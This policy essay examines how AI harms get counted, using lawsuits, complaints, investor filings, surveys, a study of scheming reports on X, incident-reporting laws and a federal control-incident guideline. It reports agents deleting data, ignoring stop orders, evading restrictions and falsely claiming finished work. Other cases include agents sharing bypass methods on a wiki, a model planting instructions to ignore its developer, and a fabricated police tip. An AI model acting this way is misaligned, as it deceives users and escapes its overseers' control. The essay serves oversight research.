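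In one of the newer cases, Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. The Focal reports that police examined his devices and that the family waited three months for information. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the family says investigators identified his long philosophical exchanges with a chatbot as a contributing factor. The parents sued in October. They had help from police and from American lawyers willing to act, and many families would have neither.

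### Records that a court can demand

During discovery, the stage before trial when each side must share relevant evidence with the other, plaintiffs can ask for internal emails, test results and logs. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that AI companies may have to disclose their design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments to plaintiffs even in cases they eventually win.

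A court can order a company to disclose chat logs soon after a lawsuit is filed. One woman sued OpenAI, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, the day after the company suspended his account. A judge gave OpenAI until April 17, eight days after she sued, to hand his chat logs to her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, by contrast, was still fighting in court over the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations months after asking for them.

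Records handed over in a lawsuit don't automatically become public, because courts often let companies mark documents as confidential. And a plaintiff can obtain only records that still exist, so under zero data retention the developer would have no conversation to hand over.

### Why trials are a poor sample

Most lawsuits end before trial. Priest and Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) why the few that reach a verdict aren't representative of the rest.

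Suppose a family would receive $10 million if it won, and each side would spend $1 million on a trial. If the family puts its chance of winning at 60%, it expects to receive $5 million after costs, so it should accept any larger offer. If the company also puts the family's chance at 60%, it expects a trial to cost it $7 million. Any payment between $5 million and $7 million would leave both better off than a trial. Such a payment exists unless the family's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the company's (the combined costs of $2 million divided by the $10 million at stake).

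Both sides can read a damning chat log, so they will probably agree that the family would win, and settle. Lawyers drop hopeless claims or never take them. The cases that go to trial are the doubtful ones in between. In Priest and Klein's model, if both sides have the same amount at stake and judge their chances fairly well, plaintiffs win about half of all trials, whatever share of the original claims was sound.

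Actual win rates often differ from 50%, partly because the two sides rarely have equal stakes. A chatbot company that loses one case can expect many more lawsuits, so it has a strong reason to settle the cases it would probably lose and try the ones it would probably win. It could then truthfully say that juries had cleared it in nine out of ten trials, but the public would learn little from that about how often its chatbot had caused harm.

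Megan Garcia brought the best-known case against Character.AI, suing the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024. A judge allowed every claim except intentional infliction of emotional distress to proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026, before any trial, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families without disclosing the terms.

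A settlement doesn't establish that the chatbot caused the death, and the earlier ruling decided only that the claims could go forward. These cases produced no verdicts against Character.AI, so they would appear in a count of lawsuits but not in a count of verdicts. If a company pays a family before the family sues and requires silence in return, the case appears in neither count.

### Complaints to consumer agencies

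Complaining to a consumer agency is free and doesn't require a lawyer. In the United States, anyone can file a report with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which uses these reports to spot patterns but doesn't resolve individual complaints.

WIRED magazine reported in October 2025 that its public-records request to the FTC for every complaint mentioning ChatGPT had returned 200, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most concerned ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but several people gave unverified accounts of delusions or paranoia that they blamed on the chatbot.

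The 200 complaints over two and a half years amount to one for every four million of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 of those users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week. ChatGPT may have harmed only a small share of them, but that share can't be estimated from the number of complaints.

WIRED's search could find only complaints from people who knew of the FTC, thought it dealt with chatbot behaviour and used the word "ChatGPT". It would have missed a complaint about "the assistant in my pharmacy's app", and people who still believed their delusions would have seen nothing to complain about. The number of complaints is useful mainly as evidence that they exist. It could double if a newspaper prompted its readers to complain, even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

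### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. They can be held liable for misleading statements, so their filings ought to be more candid than their advertising.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared the risks mentioned in 18,229 of these filings, made by 328 companies, with 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases. They used a Claude model to sort the risks and incidents into the same 24 types, and its labels closely matched a human coder's on samples of both. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the incident.

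| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk in its filings, so the incident counts as covered in the comparison. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or after the incident.

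Coverage depended heavily on who bore the harm. Filings included the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. System failures can cost a company money through recalls and lawsuits, but a harm to society, such as a weaker press in Turkey, may not cost a company like Alphabet anything.

Readers learn little about what happened even in the covered half of incidents. A company can warn that its AI "may produce errors" without revealing that it already has. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. After a covered incident, they usually left the warning unchanged or revised it only in general terms. Company size probably explains some of this silence. A $5 million settlement is about 0.001% of revenue for a company that takes in $400 billion a year.

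The share of incidents with no matching risk in the filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more open, or they may just have added AI to their standard list of warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research which found that cybersecurity warnings became less predictive of later breaches after official guidance prompted companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

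The study's incidents come from databases built mostly on press coverage, so it can't measure what companies disclose about harms that no journalist found. It also leaves out private companies, including Anthropic, TikTok, X and OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the American regulator. Matching by type of risk is also lenient, since a general warning can count as covering a very specific harm. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore treat 50% as the most that filings cover, and they don't claim that the omissions broke the law.

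### Harms without a plaintiff

Courts are most useful for learning about severe harm to a person whose family can find the evidence. The other harms discussed so far would leave weaker evidence or none.

| Harm | Would the victim know that AI was involved? | Would a lawyer take the case? | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager dies after months of conversations stored on a phone | The family might, after a search | Often | A lawsuit |
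| A coding agent deletes someone's files | Yes | Seldom | A complaint or an online post |
| A doctor who has come to rely on AI misses a growth that becomes cancer | Probably not | Sometimes | A malpractice suit that never mentions AI |
| A wrong summary costs a tenant a flat | No | Seldom | None |
| A chatbot slightly lowers the well-being of millions | No | No | None |

Class actions can combine small losses. If a faulty tool cost 100,000 tenants $50 each, the $5 million total might interest a lawyer, but someone would first have to discover the fault and identify the tenants.

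State governments can also sue without waiting for an injured person to come forward. When they sue over misleading claims, they generally don't have to prove that the product injured a particular person, so their suits can cover more than a family's. Eight attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida had done so in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits mention bad tax advice, harm to critical thinking and the collection of children's data, and Iowa's includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But most of the harms they describe are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as suicide, violence and dangerous medical advice. For the attack on Hugging Face, the states rely on OpenAI's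 own disclosures.

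## Surveys and searches of public posts

Courts and consumer agencies hear only from people who sue or complain. Researchers can instead ask a random sample of people what has happened to them, or search public posts. Criminologists have long used surveys this way, because police figures leave out crimes that nobody reports.

### How crime surveys find what the police miss

In the United States, interviewers for the National Crime Victimization Survey visit or call randomly chosen households and ask everyone aged 12 or over about crimes in the previous six months. In a typical year the survey covers about 240,000 people. Anyone who mentions a crime answers detailed questions about it, including whether the police found out.

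In *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, Tapp and Coen (2025) estimate that Americans experienced 6.7 million violent crimes, not counting murders, and that the police learned of 48% of them. They learned of 75% of car thefts, but only 25% of other household thefts and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Victims who did not report the crime gave reasons such as fear of reprisal or a belief that the police would do nothing.

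Those percentages are detection probabilities, with the police as the observer, and a similar survey could in principle estimate them for AI incidents.

The survey's estimates also depend on how it asks its questions. In 2024, statisticians randomly gave half the sample a new questionnaire. The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* describes the new questions as shorter and more specific, to help people remember. According to figures in Truman and Tapp (2026), *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, the old questionnaire gave an estimate of 13.1 million property crimes for the year, and the new one gave 17.0 million after excluding vandalism, which only the new total includes. The new questionnaire therefore raised the estimate by about 30% without any change in crime.

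Many people also refuse to take part. Only about 49% of the people selected in 2024 answered, according to Lohr (2025) in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, and the published margins of error don't account for any difference between those who answered and those who didn't. Estimates for rare crimes are also unstable. The estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, when only half the usual sample received the old questionnaire. Victims are unlikely to have changed their reporting habits that much in a year.

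### Asking people about AI

There seems to be no survey of harm from AI on anything like this scale. A poll of 3,000 people could measure common experiences, such as wasting an afternoon following a chatbot's wrong instructions, but it would provide little information about rare injuries.

Even a very large survey can measure rare harms badly. Suppose an AI system had injured one person in 10,000 during the previous six months. A survey of 240,000 people would include about 24 of them. If one in every 1,000 uninjured people also answered yes, because they misunderstood the question or blamed AI for something it hadn't done, the survey would add about 240 false reports and overstate the injuries elevenfold. The same error rate would hardly matter for a harm that affected 5% of people, because the survey would include about 12,000 real cases and 228 false ones.

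The wording of a survey question could easily make these errors worse. People may answer "Has AI ever harmed you?" with their opinion of the technology. If they are asked about a specific event, such as "In the last six months, did you follow a chatbot's advice about medicine and then need treatment?", an interviewer could follow up by asking which medicine, what the chatbot wrote and whether the conversation still exists.

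Even a well-worded question can't get an accurate answer from people who don't know what happened to them. The man who took ibuprofen with his lithium would answer no if he still thought a virus had made him ill. The tenant who lost a flat because of a faulty summary would also answer no. Another applicant might blame an algorithm for a refusal that was a person's decision. The crime survey can't count murders because it relies on interviews with victims. A survey about chatbots would likewise miss anyone who died after following their advice, unless it also asked relatives.

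A survey would be most useful for harms that people notice but don't report. If it found 200 people whose files a coding agent had deleted, and six of them had told the developer, the reporting rate would be about 3%. A developer with five reports could then estimate that there had been about 170 losses, which would be rough but far better than treating the five reports as the total.

Surveys of workers and companies could uncover incidents that are kept confidential. An engineer might report in an anonymous survey that an agent had damaged a customer database, while a manager answering for the whole company might not know about it. Five engineers at the same company might describe the same event, so the survey would have to count incidents separately from people affected. The crime survey already does this, because one robbery can have several victims.

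A survey also has to count the same kinds of events as the records it is meant to check. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (2026) leaves simple assault out of the crime victim survey's violent-crime rate before comparing it with the police total, which doesn't include simple assault. Someone comparing a survey of AI harm with the AI Incident Database would likewise have to decide whether to count near misses.

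### A search for scheming on X

Researchers can avoid the cost of interviews by searching public posts for people's descriptions of a problem. The outside researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki also searched public posts, but they were looking for ones written by the agents.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (*Scheming in the wild*, 2026) searched X, formerly Twitter, for signs that AI systems were scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers don't share. They also counted behaviour with only one of these two elements, such as openly disobeying an instruction, which they called "scheming-related". Their search covered October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026.

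The researchers collected posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded clearly irrelevant posts and was told to keep anything doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the remaining posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9, with instructions to favor an ordinary mistake as the explanation when in doubt. Posts needed a score of at least 5 to count. The researchers then merged posts about the same event and removed any that described experiments.

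| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts kept by the first model | 183,420 |
| Posts scoring 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The 183,420 items that the paper's abstract describes as "transcripts" are posts that passed a model's deliberately lenient screening.

In the incidents, agents deleted data, ignored orders to stop, got around restrictions, or claimed to have finished work they hadn't done. Most of the harm was minor or reversible, though some users permanently lost files. The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. None scored 9, and the researchers found no catastrophic case. They acknowledge that misunderstanding or lack of skill could explain several of the more damaging incidents just as well as scheming.

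### How far to trust the 698

The researchers tested Claude's scoring on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude and their combined judgement. That suggests Claude applied the scoring guide about as well as a person would.

The test is too small to show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine. Nearly all of the 183,420 posts were irrelevant, so if Claude had wrongly passed just one irrelevant post in 400, about 450 of the 895 posts would be mistakes. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 52 irrelevant posts couldn't exclude an error rate of about 6%. The researchers had also deliberately included posts with clear examples in the test.

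The researchers read the highest-scoring incidents themselves and looked into the background of some. But 516 of the 698 incidents, or 74%, had the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility. A shared chat link is hard to fake, but a screenshot can be altered or leave out the instruction that prompted the behaviour. The study is good evidence that these kinds of behaviour occur outside laboratories, though the total number of incidents is much less certain.

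The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first model rose only 1.7-fold, and the number combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints about AI therefore can't easily explain the rise in incidents.

Greater use of agents could explain the rise in incidents. Several new agents and agent tools came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people used to give models access to their email and other accounts. If people had given agents five times as much work, incidents would have risen about fivefold even if the agents behaved as before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues have no figures for use, so they can't separate the effect of greater use from a change in the agents' behaviour. People may also have become more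 likely to post screenshots after seeing other people's screenshots attract attention.

The count could also be far too low. X has many programmers and AI enthusiasts but probably few of the hospital clerks and tenants whom AI systems also affect, and employees often can't publish what happened at work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. In capture-recapture, such a small overlap would imply many cases that neither search found. But the two searches were partly looking for different things, since the database's editors want harms or near harms and many of the posts describe only an agent disobeying.

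More fundamentally, users can post only about deception they have noticed, so searching their posts for covert behaviour finds the attempts that failed to stay hidden. If models became better at hiding what they did, the number of posts could fall while scheming increased. The researchers hope to see a trend towards subtler behaviour before that happens, but a falling count on its own would be ambiguous.

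### Many weak reports about one system

A developer is unlikely to act on a post on X unless it attracts attention. In 2025 Dai and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach called aggregated individual reporting. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience, and whoever ran the scheme would decide in advance what pattern in the combined reports would trigger action. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

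The reports must be combined because one refusal by a letting company may look reasonable. Dai and colleagues contrast this with the complaints database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which sends each complaint to the bank concerned and requires it to answer the customer. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement that followed from patterns across the complaints, although academics have found worrying patterns.

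*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether a group appears in reports more often than its share of the population would suggest. Suppose 20% of a letting company's applicants belong to one ethnic group. Some groups may complain more readily than others, so the test allows up to 30% of reports to come from this group.

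One version of the test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the group's share is above 30%. In a simplified form, the money grows by 70% whenever a report comes from the group and shrinks by 30% whenever one doesn't. If the group's true share is 30% or less, the gambler can't expect to gain. If it is 50%, the money will typically pass $200 after about 60 reports. If a scheme watches ten groups and raises an alarm when the money for any group reaches $200, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however many reports arrive.

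The test has an advantage over a raw count because it requires only a limit on how much the share of harmed people who report differs between groups, not the share itself. If members of the group file at most 25% more reports per wrongful refusal than applicants in general, the alarm implies that they suffer wrongful refusals at least 20% more often than average.

The researchers replayed reports of heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination in the order they arrived. Depending on the version, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, in February 2021 at the earliest. Doctors identified the group most at risk only in later studies. However, the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and people starting a scheme from scratch would not.

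The test also can't detect harm that affects everybody equally. The flattering version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 might have produced thousands of reports without any group standing out. Detecting that kind of fault requires comparing the number of reports with the usual number, and publicity can easily distort that comparison. Whoever runs the scheme must also know who uses the system. A letting company has this information about its applicants, but an outside organisation may know little about who uses a chatbot.

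Organised false reports could defeat the test. Suppose 100 honest people report the letting company, and 20 of them belong to the group. A campaign that adds 60 false reports in the group's name would raise its share to 50% and probably set off the alarm. The company could also hide a real problem by arranging false reports in the names of people outside the group. The formula offers little protection, because it relies on a limit on false reporting that an organised campaign can exceed.

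The best defence against false reports is to tie each report to something the scheme can check, such as an application number or a stored conversation. Dai and colleagues also suggest verifying a subset of reports, or paying people whose reports reflect a real problem. If staff checked 30 of the 160 reports at random, they could expect to find about 11 false ones. Under zero data retention there may be no conversation to check, and demanding a full transcript might deter people with the most private problems.

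Who runs the scheme also matters. A developer can withdraw a faulty model quickly but may prefer to ignore the reports. An outside body can publish the reports but can't fix the model, and it may run out of money. A large customer can warn its staff and press the supplier for changes. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system in this position, which collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool for writing up appointments. An early analysis found types of error that might affect patients' safety.

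### What the press, surveys and posts each miss

News coverage depends on a journalist finding a story and a person willing to tell it. Survey interviewers ask everyone the same questions, so a dull harm is as likely to be counted as a dramatic one, provided the victim recognises it. Public posts depend on someone having an account, a screenshot and a wish to share it, but they can reveal near misses that a newspaper would never cover.

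| Harm | Press | Large survey | Search of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a programmer's files | Seldom | If it happens often enough | Often |
| A pensioner loses $300 to a cloned voice | Seldom | If she realises it was a clone | Seldom |
| A teenager dies after months of conversations | Often | Only through relatives, and too rare to estimate | If the family posts |
| An agent corrupts a bank's records | If customers notice | If staff answer candidly | Seldom |
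| A man never learns that a chatbot's advice made him ill | No | No | No |

For the last harm in the table, finding no news stories, survey answers or posts would be no more reassuring than finding no news stories, because all three methods depend on the man making a connection he never made.

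## Mandatory incident reports and their thresholds

A reporting law can require a developer to tell the government about an incident it knows of, even if no victim, journalist or researcher has noticed it. The European Union (EU), California, New York and Illinois have such laws for developers of the most capable models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws. All four laws apply only to events above a reporting threshold, and only once the developer knows about them.

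### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers who train a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. Some of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. A final amendment in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law but kept a much shorter reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

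The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report incidents. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 55 sets no fixed deadline, but a code of practice does. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Article 55 and the code of practice | EU: Article 73 |
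|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 calculations | Developers above the same computing threshold | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 calculations) | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What they must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The same harms, without the code's addition |
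| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity | 2 to 15 days depending on severity |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority |
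| What becomes public | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | A yearly report by the office | Nothing by default | Nothing by default |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by national law |

New York's penalties, as reported in eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, are small compared with the EU's. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% EU fine would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But Article 73 applies to almost nothing yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into already regulated products.

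Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) quotes California's four categories. In plain words, a critical safety incident occurs when:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured;
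- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also play a specified part in the incident, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

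California's list of reportable incidents doesn't include ordinary bad advice. If the man on lithium had died, the developer would not have had to report it there, because the chatbot had just answered a question and only one person would have died. In the EU, one death is enough if the model directly or indirectly led to it, and a developer that had signed the code would have 10 days to report it. Most of the deaths behind the lawsuits against OpenAI would probably also be reportable in the EU but not in California.

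According to Counsel Stack, which reproduces the statute, an incident report to California must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to include how much the model had been used or how the developer found the problem. Even a complete set of reports would therefore not be enough to calculate how often incidents occur relative to use.

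### The wiki posts under each law

As far as anyone has reported, the messages that OpenAI's agents left on the German wiki in May and June 2026 hurt nobody, and the main damage was thousands of unwanted posts.

| Rule | Was a report due? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Nobody died or was injured, there was no catastrophe, and the posts didn't clearly show a higher risk of one |
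| RAISE Act | No | It was not yet in force; its similar definitions would probably have given the same answer |
| Article 55 | Probably not | Cluttering a little-used wiki is hard to describe as serious harm to property |
| Code of practice | Probably not | The agents posted on a public site, which doesn't look like a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Article 73 | No | The agents were not a high-risk system, and those rules had not started |

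The incident comes closest to being reportable under California's deception category. The agents used a site outside OpenAI's systems to share ways around their restrictions, and a strict reader could call that subverting the company's controls. But posting on a public page isn't obviously a way of deceiving OpenAI, and the behaviour would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer judges that first, and if it decides the risk isn't materially higher, it files no report for officials to review.

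*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the Hugging Face attack, a far more serious event than the wiki posts, didn't meet the reporting threshold. That doesn't prove the wiki posts fell below the threshold too, because the deception category depends on what a model's behaviour reveals, not on the damage it does. Still, it would be odd to require a report for messages on a wiki but not for a break-in at another company.

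A lower threshold could have made a practical difference. If OpenAI discovered the posts on June 21, as the researchers who later found them infer, a 15-day deadline would have required it to report them to the state by July 6, five days before the attack on Hugging Face and 60 days before the public learned of the posts. Nobody can know whether officials would have acted on the report. The public might not have heard any sooner, because California exempts these reports from its public-records law.

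### Where to set the threshold

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake to settle for a law that didn't cover the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Before any of these incidents took place, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

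Supporters of SB 53 have also asked California to do more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls the law a critical first step but says California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. In August, OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

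A high threshold makes sense because it spares officials from reading many unimportant reports. Suppose developers had to report every one of the tens of thousands of episodes that Mills described in Axios. Reviewing 20,000 reports at two hours each would take about 20 officials a year. If 50 of those reports mattered, officials would have to read 400 on average to find each one, and after a few months they might well start to skim. Many reports would be false alarms. For example, an agent that tries a blocked web address may be attempting to escape or just following a broken link. A penalty of up to $1 million for each missed report would also encourage companies' lawyers to file anything doubtful.

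In 2022 the US Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed detailed rules in 2024, and companies objected to their scope, cost and overlap with other duties. The final rule was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). A broad legal duty to report AI incidents could likewise go four years without taking effect.

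But these objections mostly apply to writing and reading a full report on each minor event, and a regulator could ask for much less. Developers could report severe incidents in full and send a quarterly table of counts for everything else, with the number of agent runs they examined. The counts for twenty thousand episodes, sorted into ten types, would fit on one page. The sorting would take work, and companies would disagree about borderline cases, but developers already use software to classify what their models do.

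None of the laws in the table requires such counts. California's threshold makes sense for an emergency office, which needs to know about disasters and not about every agent that behaves oddly, but it is poorly suited to measuring how often models evade their controls.

### A duty that begins when the developer knows

California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes this New York wording from before the final amendment. The EU's deadlines depend on when the company becomes aware of the incident. Lawmakers had little choice, because a deadline that ran from the incident itself would punish companies for not reporting things they didn't know about.

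A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can't make up for slow detection. On July 18, 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company said this went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Even if SB 53 had covered false tips, its 15-day deadline would have expired about 87 days after the police received the message. Similarly, if Anthropic had reported January's break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 on the day it found out, it would have met every deadline, but the report would still have come about seven months after the break-in.

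The awareness trigger also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose two developers each have 50 reportable incidents in a year. One developer's monitors catch 80% of them and the other's catch 10%, so the first files 40 reports and the second files five. A journalist who counted the reports would conclude that the developer with weaker monitoring was eight times safer. Including usage figures in the reports wouldn't fix this, because the missing information is the share of incidents each developer's monitors catch.

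Mandatory reporting may also discourage developers from searching their old logs. A search can reveal incidents they must then report, and plaintiffs can use what they disclose, as eight states did when they sued OpenAI in October. If the reporting deadline starts only when a company has determined that an incident occurred, its lawyers also have a reason to keep an investigation open.

The strength of this effect is unclear. Anthropic searched its logs in July though no law required it to, and a company that ignores small intrusions risks a much larger one. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a company that promises to monitor its agents and doesn't could be breaking the law. But outsiders would have trouble finding out, which is ARI's complaint about verification.

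A law can deal with part of the problem by requiring developers to look for incidents as well as report them, as OpenAI's proposal for monitoring during training and evaluation would. The EU's code asks developers to consider checking police and press reports, social media and incident databases as well as their own logs, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. Neither measure sets a minimum share of incidents that developers must detect, so a developer could comply with a monitor that misses most of them.

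California also lets members of the public report directly to the Office of Emergency Services. The moderator of the German wiki could in principle have done so in June, but would have had to know that the posts came from an American company's agents, that an emergency office in California collects such reports, and that what looked like spam might be worth reporting.

### OpenAI's own rules for disclosure

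OpenAI did not disclose the wiki posts until outside researchers published them. On September 16 it announced a voluntary framework for disclosing incidents, described in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it and decide how much investigation it needs.

| OpenAI's assessment | When it publishes |
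|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, generally a complex case involving third parties | No fixed deadline; an initial notice may come earlier |

The deadline of twelve business days is a little over two weeks, about the same as California's. But the framework sets a much lower threshold than SB 53, because OpenAI says it favours transparency even when it isn't sure an incident matters. Employees who think the company has wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leaders. That option might have helped the employees who told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki.

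The six incidents that OpenAI published with the framework show what can happen below the legal threshold. In one, models used an internal software repository as a message board to swap answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate. In another, a model searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, tried disposable email accounts, and then made up a company's earnings when it couldn't find them. The earliest incident dated from October, about eleven months before the public learned of it.

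One of the six comes close to California's deception category. An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries it used to keep track of long tasks, including some to ignore messages from the developer. Reasonable people at OpenAI and in the state government could disagree about whether this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but the voluntary disclosure at least lets officials judge for themselves.

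OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, but Fried and Sabin don't report how many it checked, so readers can't calculate a rate. They can't calculate one from the framework's disclosures as a whole either, because OpenAI selects which cases to disclose. A month with two disclosures might have had as many incidents as a month with six.

OpenAI has also set no fixed date for the larger investigations, where outsiders most need a deadline. The wiki case might well have gone to a larger investigation because it involved a third party and thousands of posts, and the breach of the Australian Medicare portal could have too.

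### What the federal agencies recommend

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling "SI control incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an SI control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has imposed. The limits can be implicit, and an incident can count even if nobody is hurt.

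By that definition, the wiki posts were very probably a control incident. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They ask companies first to meet any legal duty to report, and then to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with NIST and the NSA. They also ask companies to publish details where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices don't specify a number of days.

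To improve detection, the agencies recommend planting "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches somewhere it shouldn't. They also ask companies to attack their own monitors to find out what the monitors miss, and to keep logs that agents can't alter. During an investigation, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The cross-check addresses a weakness in Anthropic's wide log search, which relied on Claude to review other Claude models. Before restarting, a company should check that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

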